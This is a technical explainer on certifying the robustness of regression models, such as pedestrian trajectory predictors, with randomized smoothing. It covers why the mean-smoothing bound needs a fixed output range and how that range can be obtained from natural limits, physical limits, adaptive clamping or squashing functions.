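# Certifying the robustness of regression models whose outputs have no natural bound

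## What does it mean to certify a regression model?

A robustness certificate for a regression model is a proven limit on how much the model's output can change when its input changes by at most a given amount. A regression model, or regressor, outputs one or more real numbers, such as a person's age or a pedestrian's position five seconds from now, whereas a classifier picks one label from a fixed list. Most certification theory was developed for classifiers, and Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, still describe regression as the less explored case.

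The certification methods that scale best to large networks average a model's outputs over random noise, and their certificates hold only if those outputs lie in a known finite range. A predicted walking path, unlike an age, has no such range, so anyone who wants to certify it this way has to impose one.

### Adversarial changes and the limits of testing

A change to the input that a person would not notice can greatly change a neural network's output. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the usual definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example for x if the two lie within a small distance of each other but f(x) ≠ f(x′). In its example, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds faint noise to it. The condition f(x) ≠ f(x′) is nearly useless for a regressor, because almost any change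 in the input changes a real-valued output a little. The definition needs a tolerance, so that a small input change is adversarial only if it moves the output further than the user can accept.

Such changes can come from ordinary errors as well as from an attacker. For example, a self-driving car's software receives pedestrians' positions from detection and tracking modules, which make mistakes. A guarantee that covers every change up to some size also covers mistakes up to that size.

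The obvious way to check a model's robustness is to attack it. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, did this to EqMotion, a neural network that predicts where pedestrians will walk. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the error fastest and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the allowed size, here 0.1. The attack raised the final displacement error (FDE), the distance between the last predicted position and the true one, from 1.12 to 1.73 metres. The worst-case error is therefore at least 1.73 metres, but it could well be higher, since another attack might find a more damaging input. Because an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case, it can't supply the upper bound that a safety argument requires.

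Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, may make the model robust but does not prove that it is. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the search for the worst input during training is only approximate, so the training procedure minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, also list a series of heuristic defences that looked sound until somebody tried a stronger attack.

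### The certificate in regression form

Let g be the model to certify, x an input, and δ a change to that input. The size ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual input numbers. Zhang and Frank write the guarantee as

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R.

If the input x changes by at most R, the certification radius, the output stays in the certified interval from g(x) − ε to g(x) + ε. The interval need not be symmetric, and Bahari and colleagues use separate lower and upper limits. When the model has several outputs, each has its own interval, and together the intervals form a box around the prediction.

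One can use the relation in either direction. Bahari and colleagues choose R based on how much input noise the application must withstand, then compute the interval. Zhang and Frank choose the tolerance ε, then look for the largest R that satisfies it.

For a classifier, the guarantee is simpler because the label either stays the same or changes. The certificate guarantees that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ smaller than R, and the radius R alone describes how good it is. A regression certificate has both an input radius and an output interval, and neither means much without the other. Widening the interval to include every possible output makes any certificate true but worthless. Comparisons between methods therefore depend on the width of the interval at a given radius and how much accuracy each method gives up to achieve it.

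A certificate guarantees that a model's prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that a classifier that is confidently wrong at x remains confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Similarly, a regressor can place a pedestrian on the wrong side of the street and still have a very tight certified interval for that input.

Robustness certificates differ from conformal prediction, which also draws an interval around a prediction. Conformal prediction uses a calibration set, a batch of held-out examples with known true values. If 90 per cent of the model's errors on that batch are below 1.5 metres, say, the method draws a margin of about 1.5 metres around each new prediction, and the true value will fall inside it in about 90 per cent of new cases. This guarantee covers the true value, but only on average over cases that resemble the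 calibration set. Bahari and colleagues stress that their certificate bounds the model's output, not where the pedestrian really goes, and that it holds for every input change within the radius, whatever distribution the change comes from. It therefore still holds when an attacker picks inputs unlike anything in the calibration set, which would break the assumption behind the ordinary conformal guarantee.

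### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an existing model f, called the base model, into one that is easier to certify. For an input x, it works as follows.

1. Draw n random vectors with one entry per input number, each entry from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level.
2. Add each vector to x, which gives n noisy copies of the input.
3. Run f on every copy.
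4. Summarise the n outputs in a single one. For a classifier this is the most frequent label, for a regressor the mean or the median.

The smoothed predictor g outputs the exact value of this summary over all possible noise, which the n copies only estimate. g is stable because when x shifts by a small δ, the distribution of its noisy copies shifts too but still largely overlaps the old one. With σ = 0.2 and a shift of size 0.1, the two distributions have about 80 per cent of their probability in common, however many numbers the input contains. The base model f therefore receives mostly the same inputs as before, and these shared inputs cannot change the summary much, however erratic f is at single points.

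For classifiers Cohen and colleagues made this exact. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the top label on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The label of the smoothed predictor then cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about the inside of f, and Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

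The inputs to that formula are probabilities, and a probability lies between 0 and 1 by definition. Papers that smooth a classifier's scores instead of its labels mostly assume the same thing, according to Anderson and colleagues: the scores are non-negative and sum to one. So the question of what range the averaged quantity has never came up in classification. It comes up at once for a regressor, since the formula for mean smoothing contains the lower and upper limits of the output explicitly. (Median smoothing has no such limits in its formula.)

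Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the user estimates it from the noisy copies and accepts a failure probability β, the chance that an unlucky draw of noise yields a wrong certificate. This chance does not depend on the attacker, and unless the draw was unlucky, the guarantee holds against every change within the radius. A small β and a large radius require many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per image at β = 0.001, which took 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names running time as the main weakness of the approach. Walking paths are much smaller inputs than photographs, and Bahari and colleagues drew only 100 copies, which they ran in parallel, so a prediction took 0.1 seconds instead of 0.07. With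 so few copies, the estimate of the mean or median is also much less precise.

Noise also lowers accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier correctly classified 67 per cent of unaltered images at σ = 0.25 and 44 per cent at σ = 1. The certificate applies only to the smoothed predictor g, so a user who deploys the base model instead, because it is faster or more accurate, has no guarantee.

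### Certificates from the weights of the network

A second family of methods analyzes the network itself and needs no predefined output range, because it computes bounds on the output. The simplest version passes intervals through the layers. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its value lies between −1 and 2. If the next operation replaces negative numbers with zero, the result lies between 0 and 2. Repeating this through the last layer gives an interval for the output.

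Plain intervals don't record how quantities depend on each other. If two neurons both pass on the same number a, and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, yet interval arithmetic gives anything from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate with depth. Better methods use bounds that are linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the dependence, and split the set of inputs into smaller pieces where the bounds are tighter. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines the two ideas, won the latest edition of the field's annual contest. Each tool in the contest receives the complete network as a file, a property to prove and a time limit. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. One reason is that deciding every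 case exactly is NP-complete for ordinary networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

The other route is to use a Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a regressor, this gives a certificate almost directly. With L = 3 and R = 0.1, the certified interval extends 0.3 to either side of the prediction, and computing it takes one run of the model. Finding a small L is harder. Multiplying the constants of the layers takes little compute, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network's output never changes nearly that much relative to its input. Designers can avoid this by building every layer with a constant of 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson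 (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that most networks of this type stopped at 32 million parameters or fewer, and their own design reaches one to two billion.

That result weakens the old complaint that Lipschitz methods scale poorly, which Zhang and Frank repeat along with the objection that these methods need access to the model's parameters. But it applies to image classifiers with an architecture that has to be trained from scratch, so it doesn't help certify an existing predictor. A standard attention layer, the core of the transformer networks now common in trajectory prediction, also has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Randomized smoothing only requires running the model, so it remains the practical choice for large existing regressors, although it requires a range for the outputs.

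### A task without a natural range

Pedestrian trajectory prediction illustrates the problem. In the setting Bahari and colleagues certified, the model receives a person's last 9 observed positions and predicts the next 12, which cover 4.8 seconds. Each position has two coordinates, so the model has 18 inputs and 24 outputs. The radius in their experiments was 0.1 metres, measured over all 18 inputs together. That allows an error of 10 centimetres in a single coordinate, or about 2.4 centimetres in all 18 at once.

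An age estimator can reject a negative age or an age of 300 without looking at any data. Zhang and Frank cite steering angles as a naturally bounded output because a steering wheel can turn only so far. The 24 coordinates have no comparable limit because they are positions on an unbounded plane.

Input noise can also make the outputs vary widely. For example, a very simple predictor might assume that a walker repeats the step between the last two observed positions twelve more times. The predicted final position is the last observed position plus twelve times that step, which amplifies errors in the two positions. An input change of size 0.1 can move the endpoint by almost 1.8 metres. Gaussian input noise with σ = 0.2 scatters each final coordinate with a standard deviation of about 3.5 metres, and because the noise is unbounded, the predicted coordinate is too.

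## Why does an averaged prediction need a bounded output range?

Mean smoothing needs a bounded output range because, without one, a model's average output around one input puts no limit on its average output around a nearby input. In the earlier example with σ = 0.2 and an input change of size 0.1, the shared 80 per cent of the noisy inputs contributes equally to both averages, so any difference comes from the other 20 per cent. If the outputs are unbounded, that 20 per cent can move the average by any amount, but if every output lies between −10 and 10 metres, it can move the average by at most 20 per cent of 20 metres, or about 4 metres.

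There is also a statistical reason: without a range, no finite number of noisy copies gives a guaranteed estimate of the average.

### The certificate for a known range

Consider a base model f with a single output that lies between l and u for every possible input. Mean smoothing replaces f by

g(x) = E[f(x + e)],

where E is the average over the Gaussian noise e.

The calculation is easier with rescaled outputs. Let h(z) = (f(z) − l)/(u − l), which equals 0 where f outputs l and 1 where f outputs u. The average of h over noisy copies of x is then

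p = (g(x) − l)/(u − l),

which is the position of the smoothed prediction within the range. For example, a prediction of 4 in a range from −10 to 10 has p = 0.7.

A user who can only run the model can estimate p but doesn't know where in the input space h is large. The certificate therefore has to cover every function with values between 0 and 1 and average p at x, including the worst case, whose average rises most when the input moves to x + δ.

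1. Moving the input from x to x + δ changes how often the noisy copies land near each point z. It multiplies their probability density there by r(z) = exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)). This factor depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance.
2. The average at x + δ is largest if h is large where r is large. Since h cannot exceed 1 and its average at x must stay p, the best choice is h = 1 for the points furthest in the direction of δ and h = 0 for all others. These points form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, here at right angles to δ. The boundary lies where exactly a share p of the noisy copies of x falls into the half-space.
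3. In the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. Moving the input by ‖δ‖ towards the half-space raises the share of copies inside it from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a.

No other function does better. To see why, call the half-space function h*, and let t be the value of r on the boundary. Inside the half-space, h* − h and r − t are both at least 0, and outside it both are at most 0. Their product (h* − h)(r − t) is therefore never negative, so its average over the noisy copies of x isn't either. Because h* and h have the same average at x, the term with t drops out, so the average of h* at x + δ is at least as high as that of h.

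Placing the half-space on the opposite side gives the largest possible fall. Both extremes occur at ‖δ‖ = R, and undoing the rescaling gives the mean-smoothing certificate:

l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ).

The formula converts p into a number of standard deviations, moves it by R/σ in each direction, and converts back. The number of inputs does not appear, because only the direction along δ matters. The worst base model outputs u on a half-space and l everywhere else. This model is consistent with everything the user knows, so nobody can prove a narrower interval from the range, the mean, σ and R alone.

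### Who proved the bound

The argument is a form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about deciding which of two distributions produced an observation. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the best test is to choose the second distribution wherever its density is highest relative to the first. Here the first distribution is that of noisy copies of x, and the second is that of noisy copies of x + δ.

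Bahari and colleagues credit mean smoothing to Cohen and colleagues, whose theorem is narrower than the formula above. They proved the lemma for functions that take only the values 0 and 1, which is enough for asking whether a classifier picks a given label. In a footnote, they attribute the extension to all values between 0 and 1 to two later papers.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) replaces each value h(z) with a random draw that is 1 with probability h(z) and 0 otherwise. The average stays the same, and the lemma for 0-1 functions also holds for random ones, so it covers any h with values between 0 and 1.

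The other proof, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), bounds the slope of the average of h. With σ = 1, the slope at a point where the average equals p is again greatest for the half-space, where it equals the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(p). So Φ⁻¹ of the average changes by at most 1 per unit of input change, or 1/σ at a general noise level. Over a distance R, it changes by at most R/σ, as in the formula. Both papers work with values in [0, 1], and the rescaling extends the result to [l, u].

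Brau and colleagues show that the classification radius follows from the same fact. Once transformed by Φ⁻¹, the probabilities of the top label and the runner-up can each change by at most R/σ, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 2R/σ. The label cannot change as long as this is less than the original gap, which is why the radius contains the factor σ/2.

### A worked example with a range of 20 metres

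Suppose one predicted coordinate lies between −10 and 10 metres, its smoothed value is 0, R = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. Then p = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) = 0 and R/σ = 0.5. Since Φ(0.5) is about 0.691, the upper end of the certified interval is −10 + 20 × 0.691, or about 3.83 metres. By symmetry, the lower end is −3.83 metres, so an input change of 10 centimetres gives a certified interval more than 7 metres wide.

The table shows how this changes with the range and the noise level, with the mean at 0 and R = 0.1 throughout.

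| Output range (m) | σ | Certified interval (m) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | 0.2 | ±1.91 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.2 | ±3.83 |
| −20 to 20 | 0.2 | ±7.66 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.08 | ±7.89 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.4 | ±1.97 |

The width of the certified interval is proportional to the output range, and doubling σ nearly halves it. Bahari and colleagues used noise levels from 0.08 to 0.4, so with the same 20-metre range, their choice of σ alone could change the width by a factor of four. As σ approaches zero, the interval grows to the whole output range, a guarantee that any model with that range satisfies. A very large σ makes the interval narrow, but only because the smoothed predictor gives almost the same answer for every input, which makes it of little use.

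The width of the certified interval also depends on where the mean lies in the output range. If the smoothed value is 8 instead of 0, p is 0.9 and the interval runs from about 5.7 to 9.3 metres, less than half as wide as before. With a maximum of 10, the average can only be 8 if most outputs are near the top of the range, which leaves little room for it to rise and limits how fast it can fall. When the mean equals a limit exactly, practically every output must equal that limit, and the interval shrinks to a point.

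For a quick estimate that doesn't depend on p, one can use the steepest slope the smoothed predictor can have anywhere. This gives a Lipschitz constant of

(u − l)/(σ√(2π)).

In the example, the Lipschitz constant is about 39.9, so an input change of 0.1 moves the smoothed value by at most 3.99 metres, slightly more than the exact bound of 3.83. The gap between the two bounds grows with the radius. At R = 0.3, the Lipschitz bound is almost ±12 metres, which exceeds the width of the output range, while the exact formula gives ±8.66.

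Salman and colleagues also state a simple Lipschitz bound for functions between 0 and 1, but with the constant √(2/π), which is twice the necessary 1/√(2π). Their constant is larger because their proof uses only the fact that outputs are at most 1 in absolute value, which is also true of functions between −1 and 1. A certificate with the larger constant is still valid, but its interval is twice as wide, ±7.98 metres in the example.

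Even the exact formula can give a looser bound than a particular model needs. Suppose the simple predictor from the previous section, which repeats a walker's last step twelve times, is applied to a walker standing still at the origin. Clamping its outputs to between −10 and 10 metres would alter only about one noisy output in 200. An input change of 0.1 can move the smoothed coordinate by at most 1.8 metres, less than half of the certified 3.83. However, calculating the 1.8 requires knowing the predictor's formula. A certificate that uses only the range and the mean must also hold for a model whose output jumps from −10 to 10 at the worst possible place.

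Each of the 24 coordinates of a predicted path needs its own range.

### Why the mean alone certifies nothing

Now remove the limits. Suppose that the user knows only that the smoothed prediction at x is m. Let f output m + M/2 on one side of a flat boundary through x, and m − M/2 on the other side. Half of the noisy copies fall on each side, so the average at x is m whatever M is. If the input moves a distance R straight across the boundary, the average changes by

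M·(Φ(R/σ) − 1/2).

With R/σ = 0.5, this is about 0.19M. That is 3.83 metres for M = 20, as in the worked example, 191 metres for M = 1,000, and 191 kilometres for M = 1,000,000. All of these models have the same average at x, so for any finite certified interval, there is a model with that average at x whose averaged prediction falls outside the interval within distance R of x. Shrinking the radius doesn't help, because for any R above zero, a large enough M can produce a change of any size.

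The construction works because adding a constant to every output shifts both averages equally and does not change their difference. Zhang and Frank conclude that the mean is uninformative when outputs are unbounded. Once the outputs have a bounded range, the mean becomes informative because it determines how much room there is above and below it. They also show that a user who knows the range but not the mean has to assume its worst value. In the example, this raises the largest possible change from 3.83 to 3.95 metres, the same figure that the overlap argument gives before rounding.

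None of this implies that every unbounded model is unstable after smoothing. The step-repeating predictor has no output limits, yet its smoothed version moves by at most 1.8 metres. The trouble is that its mean does not distinguish it from a model with an enormous jump. Some further fact has to rule that model out, and a range is the simplest one. (A limit on the variance of the noisy outputs would also do.)

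A limit on one side isn't enough. A predicted distance, for example, cannot be negative but may have no maximum. Suppose its smoothed value is 10 metres, again with R/σ = 0.5. With an assumed maximum of 20 metres, the certified interval runs from 6.2 to 13.8 metres. With a maximum of 100 it runs from 3.7 to 21.7, and with a maximum of 10,000 it runs from 1.7 to 48. Setting the maximum higher than necessary therefore loosens both ends of the interval. As the maximum increases, the lower end falls towards 0, the limit already known. The upper end grows slowly, because non-negative outputs that average 10 can be very large only with a very small probability, but it grows without limit. *Detection as Regression* (2020), which certifies object detectors, treats mean smoothing as failing if either l or u is infinite.

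### Estimating the mean from noisy copies

So far we have treated the smoothed value g(x) as known exactly. In practice we estimate it by averaging the model's outputs on n noisy copies of x, so the certificate also needs a proven limit on the error of that average.

Classification is easy in this respect because each noisy copy either receives the top label or doesn't, and exact confidence intervals exist for such counts. Real-valued outputs are harder because rare, extreme values can shift the average without appearing in a sample. Suppose a model outputs one billion metres for one in a million noisy copies of an input and 0 for the rest. Its true average is 1,000 metres, but a user who draws 100 copies will see only zeros 99.99 per cent of the time, and so usually can't distinguish it from a model that always outputs 0.

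In 1956, Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a theorem that formalizes this difficulty. Suppose a procedure uses n samples to produce an interval that contains the true mean with probability at least 95 per cent for every distribution with a finite mean. Then, for any such distribution and any number, the interval must contain that number with probability at least 95 per cent. Such an interval is useless, because even if the true mean is 0, it must contain one million at least 95 per cent of the time, and also one billion.

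The proof generalises the example by taking any distribution and mixing in a single far-away value with a tiny probability q. However small q is, the mixture can have any mean if the value is placed far enough out. The n samples contain the far-away value with probability at most nq, so for small enough q they almost always look like samples from the original distribution. A procedure that is right for the mixture must therefore include the mixture's mean even when the samples come from the original.

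A known range removes the problem by limiting what the unseen outputs can contribute. If all outputs lie between −10 and 10 metres, an event with a probability of one in a million can alter the average by no more than 0.02 millimetres. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 makes this into a usable margin. With probability at least 1 − β, where β is the failure probability, the average of n independent samples differs from the true mean by at most

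(u − l)·√(ln(2/β)/(2n)).

For a range of 20 metres and β = 0.05, the margin is about 2.7 metres with 100 samples and 0.27 metres with 10,000. Reducing it to 10 centimetres takes about 74,000 samples. The range also affects how many samples the user needs, and doubling it quadruples that number for the same margin.

For a valid certificate, one adds the margin to the sample average before computing the upper end of the interval and subtracts it before computing the lower end. In the worked example, this widens the interval from ±3.83 metres to about ±6.0 with 100 samples, or ±4.1 with 10,000. Dividing β by 24 guarantees all 24 coordinates at once, but raises the margin at 100 samples from 2.7 to 3.7 metres.

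These intervals are for the exact smoothed predictor g. A deployed system outputs a new sample average instead of g, and that average has its own error. Covering this error adds another 2.7 metres at 100 samples, with a further chance β of failure. The total is then almost ±9 metres, while the range alone guarantees ±10.

The algorithm in the 2024 version of Bahari and colleagues' paper puts the sample average directly into the formula for the certified interval, with no margin for its error. The resulting interval is therefore an estimate of the certified interval and isn't proven. The typical error is probably much smaller than Hoeffding's margin, which has to allow for outputs split between the two ends of the range. The step-repeating predictor's outputs have a standard deviation of about 3.5 metres, so the average of 100 samples will usually be within 0.7 metres of the true mean. But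 this figure assumes that the sample average is approximately normally distributed, which isn't guaranteed at any fixed sample size. Zhang and Frank use the same kind of approximation to estimate variances and gradients, and they list the lack of a strict finite-sample guarantee as a limitation. Other inequalities can give a tighter margin than Hoeffding's by using the observed spread of the outputs, but they also depend on the output range.

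The limits l and u must hold for practically every input, including paths that no real walker would produce, because Gaussian noise can move an observed path anywhere. Sampling cannot establish such limits. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all give outputs between −4 and 4 metres, the sample could easily have missed an event with a probability of one in 10,000, and it puts no limit on the outputs in that event. The range has to come from the meaning of the output (an angle, for example, has a natural range), from an analysis of the network, or from an operation such as clamping that forces every output into the range.

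## Where can a range come from when the task has none?

If a task has no natural range, the limits l and u can come from physics, from the model's own earlier outputs or from a function that squeezes all numbers into a finite interval. They must be fixed in advance and the same for every input. A narrow range tightens the certified interval but alters more of the model's outputs. The certificate covers the altered model, which affects what it guarantees about the original.

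The examples below still use R/σ = 0.5 unless stated otherwise. At this ratio, the certified interval for a prediction in the middle of the range extends 19 per cent of the range's width on either side.

### Natural limits

Even a natural range can be too wide to give a useful certificate on its own. Zhang and Frank use a range of 0 to 116 years for a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph. The certified interval is ±22 years for a predicted age of 58, and 15 to 51 for a predicted age of 30. They accept a shift of up to 6 years. A certificate that uses just the range and the mean keeps a prediction of 58 within that tolerance only if R is at most 0.13σ.

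A natural limit applies to the true value, but the model's output may fall outside it. An age estimator whose last layer is linear can output −4 for a noisy photograph, so its outputs need clamping. Clamping does little harm, because moving a prediction to the nearest point of an interval that contains the true age never increases its error. However, the average prediction over many noisy copies of a photograph can get worse, because clamping may remove errors on one side that would have cancelled errors on the other.

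The certified interval also depends on how the range enters the formula. Zhang and Frank state their certificate for outputs between −M and M and set M = 116 for ages. Taken literally, this allows ages down to −116 and doubles the width of the range. In the mean-smoothing formula, the certified interval for a predicted age of 30 would then run from −16 to 69. Subtracting 58 from every age gives limits of ±58 and avoids the doubling.

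Angles run from −180 to 180 degrees, which gives ±69 degrees for a prediction of 0. Another problem is that angles wrap around, so −179 and 179 are almost the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the range, and their average, 0, points the other way. Zhang and Frank's certificate does not account for this and treats angles as ordinary bounded numbers. A model can avoid the problem by predicting the sine and cosine of the angle, each of which lies between −1 and 1.

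### Physical limits

A pedestrian's position has no natural limit, but the natural limit on their speed bounds how far they can move in a given time. If nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second and the predicted steps are 0.4 seconds apart, then after k steps each coordinate lies within 1.2k metres of its last observed value. The table shows the resulting certified intervals for a predicted displacement of 0.

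| Step | Time (s) | Output range (m) | Certified interval (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | ±1.2 | ±0.46 |
| 4 | 1.6 | ±4.8 | ±1.84 |
| 8 | 3.2 | ±9.6 | ±3.68 |
| 12 | 4.8 | ±14.4 | ±5.51 |

Using ±14.4 metres for all steps would make the first interval twelve times as wide as necessary, so the range should grow with the time step. The certified bounds that Bahari and colleagues computed for each step of a smoothed EqMotion were also larger for later steps.

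The last observed position is part of the input, so an attacker can move it. If the range moved with it, l and u would differ between x and x + δ, and the formula would no longer apply. The solution is to certify the displacement from that position, using limits that are the same for every input, and then add the position back. An input change of size 0.1 moves the last observed position by at most 0.1 metres, so the last interval in the table becomes ±5.61.

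These intervals are wide compared with how far people walk in 4.8 seconds. Someone walking along one axis at 1.3 metres per second covers 6.2 metres in that time. For a predicted displacement of 6.2 metres, the certified interval runs from 0.8 to 10.3 metres. This corresponds to average speeds between 0.2 and 2.2 metres per second, so the interval covers both a walker who almost stops and one who starts to jog.

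Lowering the assumed top speed narrows the intervals in proportion, but then the model cannot predict faster movement correctly. A runner at 4 metres per second covers 19.2 metres, while the clamped prediction stops at 14.4, an error of at least 4.8 metres. Raising the limit to 6 metres per second would cover this runner but double the width of every range. The formula also ignores part of the physical constraint because it treats the two coordinates separately. A top speed confines the final position to a circle of radius 14.4 metres, but two separate ranges allow a square whose corners are 20.4 metres from its centre.

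### Adaptive clamping

Bahari and colleagues take the range from the model's predictions on its training data, a method they call adaptive clamping. It works as follows.

1. Run the predictor on every input in the training set.
2. For each of the 24 output coordinates, record the smallest and the largest predicted value. These become l and u for that coordinate.
3. For a new input, run the predictor on the noisy copies and clamp each output coordinate to its range.
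4. Average the clamped outputs and apply the mean-smoothing formula with the same l and u.

For example, suppose the training predictions for the final x-coordinate run from −7 to 9 metres. A noisy output of 12.3 metres is then clamped to 9. The range is 16 metres wide, so a smoothed prediction of 1 metre has a certified interval of ±3.06 metres. The clamping in the third step is necessary because, as Bahari and colleagues note, a new input may produce a prediction outside the recorded limits.

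The range is "adaptive" in that it depends on the training data and the coordinate, but it does not change with the individual test input. Bahari and colleagues' algorithm takes l and u as fixed inputs, as the formula requires, so the range for the final position must be wide enough for the fastest person in the training set even when the model is predicting the path of someone who barely moves.

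Unlike a physical limit, this range does not require the user to guess a top speed, and it grows automatically with the time step if later predictions vary more. It also reflects differences between directions. If most people in the training scenes walk along a corridor, the range across the corridor will be much narrower than the range along it.

Limits recorded on clean training inputs can be too narrow for the smoothed predictor, which averages outputs on noisy inputs. For example, the final coordinates of the step-repeating predictor scatter with a standard deviation of about 3.5 metres at σ = 0.2. If the range is −7 to 9 metres and the unperturbed prediction is 6 metres, about 20 per cent of the noisy outputs exceed 9 metres and are clamped. Recording the limits on noisy copies of the training inputs would reduce this clamping but widen the range.

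The other weakness is that the minimum and maximum each depend on a single prediction. Suppose a tracking error in one training example makes the model predict a final position of 60 metres, while the other 9,999 predictions still lie between −7 and 9. The range now runs from −7 to 60, and the certified interval for a smoothed prediction of 1 metre widens from [−2.1, 4.1] to [−3.9, 9.7]. This one example more than doubles the width of the certified interval for every future input.

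Even without errors, more training data can only widen the range. If the predictions for a coordinate follow a normal distribution, the expected distance between the smallest and the largest is about 6.5 standard deviations for 1,000 examples and 8.8 for 100,000. This distance grows faster if extreme predictions are more common than in a normal distribution.

A user could replace the extremes with quantiles, for example by setting l and u so that 0.1 per cent of the training predictions fall below l and 0.1 per cent above u. With 10,000 examples, this ignores ten predictions at each end, so the single error at 60 metres no longer affects the range. For normally distributed predictions, the range shrinks from about 7.7 standard deviations to 6.2. Cutting off 1 per cent at each end reduces it to 4.7, which makes the certified interval about 40 per cent narrower than with the extremes.

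Clamping to quantiles changes some of the model's predictions on ordinary data. With 1 per cent cut off at each end, it alters 2 per cent of the training predictions in each coordinate. Some of these are mistakes, but others are correct predictions of unusual movements, such as a person running across a street. The smoothed predictor will underestimate how far such a person moves, and the certified interval around its output can exclude the position that the original model correctly predicted. These may be the cases that matter most for a self-driving car, so it seems better to remove faulty training examples by inspection than to cut off a fixed share at each end.

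### Value ranges in reinforcement learning

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Many agents use a network to estimate the value of each available action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now, and then pick the action with the highest value. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify such agents against small changes in what they observe. They list the unknown range of the action values as one of two difficulties that classification does not have.

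Their solution resembles adaptive clamping. They let the agent act, record the action values along the way and take the limits V_min and V_max from these records. Their account of the computing cost includes noisy copies at each step, so the range apparently reflects noisy observations too. They then clip the network's outputs on noisy observations to this range and average them. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the averages for the best action and the runner-up, the agent's choice cannot change within the radius

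R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min))).

This is the classification radius with rescaled action values in place of probabilities. To allow for sampling error, Wu and colleagues subtract a Hoeffding margin from Q₁ and add it to Q₂. With their 10,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.05 for each bound, the margin is 1.2 per cent of the range. The best action must therefore lead by at least 2.4 per cent of the range before they can certify anything.

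Suppose the two averages are 6 and 5. If the range is 0 to 10, the margin is 0.12 and the certified radius is about 0.1σ. If the range is −45 to 55, the required lead is 2.4, but the averages differ by only 1, so there is no certificate. A range that is too wide can therefore remove the certificate, whereas in the regression examples it still leaves a valid interval.

Wu and colleagues point out that the certificate is sound for any choice of V_min and V_max because the outputs are clipped to that range. A range that is too narrow can still harm the agent's performance. For example, if two actions both have values above V_max on every noisy copy, clipping sets both to V_max, and the agent cannot rank them.

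They also certify a lower limit on the agent's total reward over a whole episode. For this they don't estimate the range but take it from the specification of the game, which costs no computation and does not depend on the trained network. Their bound starts from the average reward under noise and subtracts

((J_max − J_min)/σ) · √(2/π) · ε√H,

as well as a margin for sampling error. Here J_min and J_max are the limits of the total reward, H is the number of steps, and ε is the largest change to a single observation. The factor √H appears because the attacker can change every observation. As an illustration, take the final scores in the video game Pong, which run from −21 to 21, with σ = 0.03, ε = 0.001 and the 500 steps that Wu and colleagues use. The formula then subtracts 25 points, more than the difference between a draw and the worst possible defeat. Using the smallest valid constant,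 1/√(2π), would halve this to 12.5.

Wu and colleagues concede that this bound is too loose for practical use, and they prefer one based on percentiles, which needs no range. Specified limits are safer as statements about the task than recorded values, which reflect only what the agent does, but they are much wider because they have to cover everything that could happen in a complete game.

### Squashing functions

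Clamping leaves outputs inside the range unchanged and cuts off the rest. A squashing function instead compresses all real numbers smoothly into a finite interval. The usual example is the sigmoid

s(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(y − c)/k)),

which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the centre c. The scale k determines how gradually it rises. Because the squashed outputs lie between 0 and 1, one can certify the regressor in three steps.

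1. Apply s to the output for each noisy copy and average the results. Call the average p.
2. Compute the certified interval for p with l = 0 and u = 1, which runs from Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ).
3. Convert p and both ends of the interval back to the original scale with the inverse function, c + k·ln(p/(1 − p)).

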